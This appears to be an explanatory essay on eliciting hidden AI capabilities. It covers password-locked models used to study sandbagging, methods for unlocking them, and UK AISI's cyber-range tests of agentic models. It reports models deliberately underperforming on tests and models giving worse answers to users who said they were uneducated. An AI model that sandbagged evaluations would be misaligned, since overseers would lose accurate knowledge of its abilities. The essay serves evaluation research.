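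The checker also contributes information. Choosing one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which is as much information as an AIME answer contains. Random guessing can do so well on the AIME at large k because the checker already has the answer and only one guess has to match it. A proof checker such as Lean does not need the answer beforehand, but generating all the failed attempts still takes compute.

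## Password-locked models: skills that ordinary prompts do not show

A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts shows its skill occasionally, but other skills may never appear under ordinary prompts. A tester who tries a dozen such prompts may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill. This error matters most in safety testing, where developers decide how to release a model partly by what it seems unable to do.

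The error is hard to study in ordinary models, because nobody has a list of the skills that testers have missed. Researchers can get round this by hiding a skill themselves. They train a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so they can measure how much of it a method brings out without the password:

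recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

If a model gets 20 percent right when locked and 80 percent with the password, a method that raises its score to 65 percent has recovered 75 percent of the hidden performance.

### The first locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

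To lock programming skill behind a password, they fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights on good solutions when the password was present and on a much weaker model's solutions when it was absent. Without the password, the locked model therefore made the kinds of mistakes a weak model makes. They did the same for mathematics, explaining errors in code, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

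The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill that was already there. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

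Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But training on examples from an area that had not been locked did not work very well.

Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below the level they reached with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some safety tests. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

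Rewarding correct answers instead of demonstrating them also recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining errors, but it did much worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it gave too few correct answers to reward.

### *The Elicitation Game*

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on two kinds of model. One had an ordinary password lock. The other had a password lock and circuit breaking, a further round of training that pushes the model's internal numbers away from their usual values whenever the password is absent. The researchers designed this second kind to be harder to unlock than a model whose lock changes only the output.

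Activation steering changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs, without changing its weights. In a common version, researchers average these numbers separately over prompts where the model performs well and prompts where it performs badly. They then add the difference between the averages to push the model towards good performance.

Prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. A tester who used only prompts would have judged the multiple-choice skill correctly but wrongly reported that the same kind of model couldn't write the code. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

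The popular saying is literally true of all these models, since the password is a prompt that works. But the saying doesn't help someone who doesn't know the password and can't guess it.

### Why steering failed, and when it works

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that earlier attempts at steering failed because of how people did it. (Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test.) They measured where a model's internal state lies on a line running from locked to unlocked behaviour. In one small Qwen model, the state was at −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the state had moved about 60 percent of the way, to roughly +30, and then rose sharply, so a moderate push in the right direction can have no visible effect.

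Their method sets the number to the value it has when the prompt includes the password, at a few well-chosen layers. Across eleven locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, it recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 94 and 99 percent on two locked Mistral models that Hofstätter's team had released, but only 44 percent on a Gemma model.

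To find the right value, Le and colleagues needed to see the model perform well a few times, and they used the password for this. A tester who has the password doesn't need the method. Without the password, they recovered only about 28 percent. The method would be more useful to someone who can get honest performance on a harmless task, because values measured on school science questions brought out about 90 percent of a model's locked knowledge of hazardous subjects.

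The method did not work on circuit-broken models. On one from *The Elicitation Game*, recovery seemed to be 89 percent when scoring was based only on which answer letter the model favoured. But the text the model wrote was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35 percent when answers had to be coherent.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why the choice of layer matters. In their account, early layers record that the model should answer badly, and a later layer reads this record and determines the answer. Correcting the record too early fails because later layers write it again, and correcting it too late fails because the answer is already determined. Editing a single layer restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs on models without circuit breaking. The same kind of edit failed at every layer of the circuit-broken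 models, where a band of layers keeps changing the internal state.

They did unlock the circuit-broken models another way. They saved the internal numbers the network computes when it reads the password, and made them available to every layer while the model answered questions without the password. This is close to typing the password, so it's mainly evidence that circuit breaking had left the skill intact.

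### No method wins everywhere

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on both kinds of Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Base" and "instruct" refer to the version of Mistral that was locked.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
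|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

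On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, the method earlier work had recommended. Fine-tuning may have done worse because Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from MMLU, while Hofstätter's team had built the locks with questions about hazardous knowledge. Training on examples from outside a lock had already worked poorly in 2024. The fine-tuning results also varied a lot from run to run.

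The circuit-broken base model shows the risk of relying on one kind of prompt. With five solved examples, it scored 26.8 percent, about the same as guessing among four options, so a tester could reasonably have concluded that it lacked knowledge of the subject. It scored 60.8 percent when the software began the model's reply with a phrase committing it to the correct answer.

Scores well below 25 percent can also suggest hidden knowledge. A model that knows nothing should be right about a quarter of the time, so one that is right only 15 percent of the time may be using its knowledge to avoid the right answers, or it may just be failing to give readable ones. Locks that imitate a weaker model, like those from 2024, don't produce this sign.

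### A skill that nobody hid

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found hidden skills in image generators that nobody had trained to underperform. They trained small models to draw large or small circles in red or blue, using a list of numbers for colour and size as the prompt. The training images included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to learn that colour and size can vary separately.

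The researchers saved copies of each model during training and asked each copy for small blue circles. A separate network, trained to recognise colour and size, judged the results. With ordinary prompts, some of the five models succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others still failed.

Two other methods worked on all five models from about step 6,000. One added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as "blue", inside the network. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

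Both methods failed on earlier copies of the model and began to work at about the same point in training. If they had supplied the missing skill, they should have worked on the earlier copies too. Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained model that reads the prompt and put it into earlier copies of the same model. Copies from about that point onward could then draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts. So the models first learned to vary colour and size separately, and only later learned to connect that skill to the prompt.

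In a more realistic test with photographs of faces, the model had to combine "female" and "with hat", which it had not seen together in training. Changing the model's internal state produced the right images from roughly step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million steps, so testing with ordinary prompts alone would have missed the skill.

These were image models learning simple concepts, so the result is only suggestive for language models. It partly supports people who respond to every failure by suggesting another prompt, since exaggerating the colour is a change to the prompt. But that change made no difference before step 6,000, when the model had not yet learned the skill.

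### When a failed search justifies "it cannot"

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the skill was there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a probability h that a model has a skill, and the method finds such a skill with probability d when it exists. If the method finds nothing, the probability becomes

P(skill | nothing found) = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

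If h is 20 percent and a method that finds 95 percent of hidden skills fails to find one, the probability that the model has the skill falls to about 1 percent. With a method that finds 30 percent, it falls only to about 15 percent. Trying ten similar prompts may add little, because they may all fail for the same reason. Locked models let testers estimate d, the share of hidden skills a method finds. If a method can't bring out a skill that testers know a locked model has, its failure on a new model is weak evidence that the skill is absent.

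If the concern is what *people* could do with a model, testers need to be at least as capable as those people to rule it out. If a hundred full-time specialists with good tools can't get the model to help with an attack, a lone amateur with the same access probably can't either. This conclusion can become outdated as people invent better scaffolds and training methods. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can then repeat the tests and restrict access if necessary. Once the weights are public, testers would have to anticipate everything that anyone might invent.

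The concern may instead be how the *model* will behave on new inputs, even if nobody is trying to bring out the skill. It is much less reassuring here that skilled prompting fails to bring out the skill, because a locked model could fail every test and then receive its password in ordinary use. To argue that this won't happen, testers need to train the model on the task and find that its performance stays low.

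Even that argument works only if the training would have exposed the skill. The training tasks have to include the kind on which the model underperforms, which might be only the few that matter most. Demonstrations also have to be at least as good as what the model can do, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people writing the demonstrations. Training with rewards doesn't need demonstrations, but it can't strengthen a method that the model never tries.

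In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had testers try this kind of search without knowing which models were locked. Prompting was unreliable. The locked models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. Training on one correct demonstration of the same task restored every locked model's full performance, but training on other tasks did not work.

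But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models without a lock, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. This hardly matters to a tester who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, because the higher score is the relevant one either way. Anyone accusing a model or its developer of concealing something, however, would need more evidence than a higher score.

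A claim that a model can't do something is therefore strongest when testers have used several different methods, including training on good examples, and have shown that those methods reveal skills known to be hidden in a model. Even then, the claim applies only to particular people or conditions. Official testers face the same limits, and they usually have little time.

### Do locked models resemble natural ones?

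These estimates of how well a method works come from skills that researchers hid on purpose, and natural cases may be harder. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can follow one simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. They also trained their models to do the task well with the password, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out.

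To check whether fine-tuning had made the locks too shallow, the researchers compared very small models that had the lock from the start of training with models that received it afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That was still a small number of examples, which is reassuring, but the task was a toy puzzle about applying simple functions in sequence.

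The way a model came to underperform also affects which methods work. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some models to answer badly when the prompt suggested a test, without a fixed password. Their method also worked on these models when the answer was a single letter, but it usually failed when the underperformance was spread over a longer written answer. The direction they had measured for models told to underperform also recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock. A tester who has practised on one kind of lock may therefore be unprepared for another.

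Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals it developed in training. But they add that a model that reasons in writing about underperforming could be easier to catch than a locked one.

The few known natural cases don't look much like locks. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Nobody noticed chain of thought or the use of filler tokens until someone tried the right format. In the image models, the link between the prompt and the skill was unfinished. No training had taught any of these models to resist attempts to draw out a skill, so people may find such skills through ordinary persistence more easily than locked ones, though nobody knows in advance where to look.

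A locked model also can't represent a skill that nobody has ever brought out. Researchers can score a method only against performance they have already seen, which in these experiments is the performance with the password. If no known prompt, edit or training method could bring out a skill, researchers would have no such baseline and couldn't tell that a method had missed it.

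## Cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute: stating a capability with its conditions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before and after release, and has to judge what they could do for someone determined to misuse them. Its tests of hacking ability are a useful case because it is easy to tell whether an agent has reached its goal in a simulated network. It is harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the instructions, tools and computing time the testers gave it.

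### How AISI looks for a model's best performance

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's researchers follow when trying to bring out a model's abilities. They vary the prompt, for instance by encouraging the model to plan or split up the task. They may also give it tools such as a command line, have it produce several answers and choose the best, put it in a scaffold that lets it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. Research that AISI cites suggests that such techniques can improve performance by as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would. Much of that gain comes from tools and scaffolds, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of better wording alone.

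Every experiment needs a baseline to show what a technique added. The checklist also calls for a pilot study, which can catch failures unrelated to the skill being tested, such as the formatting problem that hid a Qwen model's ability at school mathematics. AISI's researchers report the techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

A prompt can fit the test too closely. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50 percent chance of solving each task with any of the prompts. The best prompt will probably score about 63 percent by luck alone, but it will score about 50 percent on 50 new tasks. The standard precaution in machine learning is to develop a prompt on one set of tasks and score it on a separate set.

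AISI's checklist follows this practice by requiring researchers to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks influences the development of the method. It also covers the opposite problem, in which the development tasks differ so much from the test tasks that a good method stops working. For example, a prompt tuned on ten-minute puzzles may work poorly for an agent that has to work for two days. Keeping separate tasks for testing is difficult with whole simulated networks, because each one can take months to build and testers can't set aside hundreds of them.

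How hard the testers should try depends on whose misuse they are worried about. AISI distinguishes between malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. An amateur may not know which prompt to write or whether the output is any good. A well-funded group can hire people who know both, and can afford to run many agents at once. As with the password-locked models, a failed search is mainly evidence that people no more capable than the searchers would fail too.

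### Longer tasks need more tokens

Until recently, most tests of AI agents set one limit on how many tokens an agent could use and reported one score. AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability* raised the limit step by step and recorded how scores changed on tasks from cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare.

On AISI's own set of short, self-contained cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token limit. Around 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two public tests of software engineering by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example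 by running a program and seeing whether it fails. A model answering a medical question gets no such feedback.

Some of the extra tokens go into one long attempt, in which the agent can explore and correct its mistakes. Others go into separate attempts, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. One success in ten may be enough for a hacker, who can see which attempt worked. But failed attempts on a real network may alert its owners. AISI notes that its simulated networks, which it calls ranges, have had no penalty for setting off alerts, so repeated attempts carry less risk there than they might elsewhere.

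To find out how many tokens a task needs, the researchers took the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. They compared it with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is roughly a power law,

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

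AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's takes billions. This rises faster than the formula allows, because with an exponent of 1 an hour-long task would take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The rule is therefore best read as a rough guide to the number of tokens. The data leave out tasks that no model solved, so the formula can estimate how many tokens a model will need if it solves a task, but it can't predict whether the model will solve it.

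A fixed token limit therefore stops the longest tasks first. A long task can fail because small errors add up, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, or because the agent runs out of tokens, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. An earlier AISI range called "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Even with enough tokens, most attempts failed at first. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

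### The same models at two budgets

AISI summarises results on its cyber tasks with an 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the best current models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

With the small budget, a task that takes a person 8 hours is four times as long as the model's horizon, so the model will usually fail. With the large budget, the same task is well within the horizon, so the model will usually succeed. The weights are the same in both cases, and the improvement doesn't require a better prompt. A tester who used only the small budget might have reported that the model couldn't do 8-hour tasks.

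The figures also show that the token limit isn't the only obstacle. The large budget is 20 times the small one. If the model failed only because it ran out of tokens, the power law implies that its horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, to 40 hours or more, but it grew only 7-fold. Part of the difference may be that the formula describes the success that uses the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success 80 percent of the time. Some long tasks probably also need skills that the model lacks or uses unreliably, and no budget within this range made up for that.

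The token budget also affects estimates of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months. Over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper when measured with 50 million tokens, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If the 4.7-month estimate also held for that year, the horizon would have doubled roughly every three months at the larger budget. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test.

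AISI now reports results at several token budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. This gives testers a reason to stop other than running out of money. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 likewise shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score.

### Zero Energy

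On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The table adds run counts and medians from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

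| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of reliability, though they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The result is also unlikely to come from a prompt fitted to the test, because the models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

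The testers didn't supply the method either. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. In the Tower of Hanoi run with twenty disks, by contrast, people had split up the task and put the strategy in the prompt.

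Token limits would have mattered here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens. If tokens cost about the same in every run, the $50 run used roughly 22 million. With the old limit of 2.5 million, AISI would probably have recorded twelve failures.

AISI reports that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. It also reports that automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them.

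A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will test that starting point separately from one outside the network.

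Other test conditions could have raised or lowered the result. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve on it.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, too. The two findings needn't conflict, because the targets and starting positions were different, but they would seem to if they were reported only as "can break into hardened networks" and "cannot".

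### Newer training or a better prompt?

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure counts against the view that prompting decides everything. Sol came out in July 2026, only months before the test, and both Astra models succeeded when given just a short statement of the objective. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's newer models learned something in training that Sol did not, or learned it much more reliably.

A modest improvement in individual skills could have been enough to change the result. On Irregular's short tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent in simulated network attacks and Sol averaged 94 percent. In finding and exploiting software flaws, they averaged 100 and 85 percent. If a task required 32 independent steps, each with a 94 percent chance of success, an agent that couldn't recover from mistakes would finish it only about 14 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't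 describe Zero Energy, but it illustrates how models with similar scores on short tests can get opposite results on a long one.

But the comparison doesn't establish that Sol *couldn't* have done it. Thesis9 reports that AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The number of attempts also matters. Twelve straight failures, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22 percent.

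The comparison also doesn't isolate training time or any other single ingredient. "Newer training" covers the size of the network, the text it learned from and the rewards in post-training, and OpenAI may have changed all three. In the later 6.2 generation, Sol is the cheaper line and Astra the more expensive one, so part of the gap might be between product lines rather than generations. A model trained to work for long periods may also make better use of the same scaffold. The scaffold and the training would then both contribute to the gap, with no single correct way to divide it between them.

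A fairer comparison would test each model at several budgets, both with a plain prompt and with the best prompt and scaffold that testers could develop for it on other ranges. If the older model caught up, its earlier shortfall was largely due to elicitation. If it fell short in every condition, there would be a much stronger case that training explained the gap. Testers could also give the older model a correct plan without the details. If it then succeeded, it could carry out the plan but had not been able to come up with it.

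### How much ability do released models still hide?

Some researchers think that released models have many abilities nobody has discovered yet. Their main evidence is that people kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Developers now move to the next model before anyone has fully explored the last one, so the number of undiscovered abilities may be growing. They argue that failing to think of an example today proves little, because people in 2020 couldn't have listed the techniques of 2023 either.

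Others think that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the abilities that are easy to elicit, at least in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. These sceptics say that when current models fail, the cause often looks like shallow reasoning rather than a poor prompt. Detailed prompts written for one task also contain human work, so success with them doesn't come entirely from the model's hidden ability. The sceptics accept that much larger budgets would help, but expect the next model to achieve the same results for much less.

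One way to settle the matter would be to test whether today's techniques bring the best models from a year or more ago up to the current level. AISI's compute study partly answers this for one technique, larger token budgets. Older models improved with more tokens but gained less than newer ones, so a larger budget alone didn't close the gap. The result also supports the other side, because it means that a test with a small budget misses more of a new model's ability than it did of an old one's. I expect this untapped ability to be largest on long tasks where the agent can check its progress, and smallest on short questions that developers already train for.

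Ability can also grow without any change to the weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of such growth: more computation while the model runs; the system around the model, such as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose; and access to something the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or a government's specialist knowledge.

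Their examples suggest that these gains can be large. A Qwen model with only 4 billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A good scaffold can also spread freely once someone publishes it, whereas training a leading model is very expensive.

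Not all of this is untapped ability in the model. If a model needs a classified database to complete a task, the database supplies part of the result, much as the hints did in the mathematics competition. This distinction matters less for safety, because the harm would be the same wherever the ability came from. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that tests before release may not anticipate everything. They call on researchers to evaluate ways of governing the systems, companies, agents and cloud services involved. They accept that the underlying model may remain the main constraint on performance, and want these measures to be used alongside tests of models.

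### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign it to using state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. The code suggests changing the amount of computation, the scaffold and the tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, the elicitation effort should match what the relevant malicious users could realistically manage and how people are expected to use the model.

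This is a more practical standard than finding everything a model could ever do, which no test can achieve. Goemans and colleagues likewise describe developers as moving towards asking what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. The answer can change after release as tokens become cheaper. The phrase "state of the art" also doesn't specify how many tokens testers should use. AISI's check for whether a model's reach is still rising would help them decide, at least for tasks where success is easy to recognise.

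### Writing the claim down

A capability claim is much easier to check, and to compare with others, if it names the task, the model, the scaffold, the budget, the success rate and who supplied the method. Anything else that made the task easier or harder belongs there too. The same details make a negative result more accurate. "GPT-5.6 Sol did not compromise Zero Energy in any of AISI's attempts" is a finding, while "GPT-5.6 Sol cannot compromise a hardened network" is a guess about prompts, budgets and networks that nobody has tried. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the claim could read:

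In November 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The model worked as an agent with a Linux computer and no internet access. It compromised the simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, using a median of 73.1 million tokens ($168). The testers supplied only the objective, and the model devised the method. However, it faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave it extra starting access.
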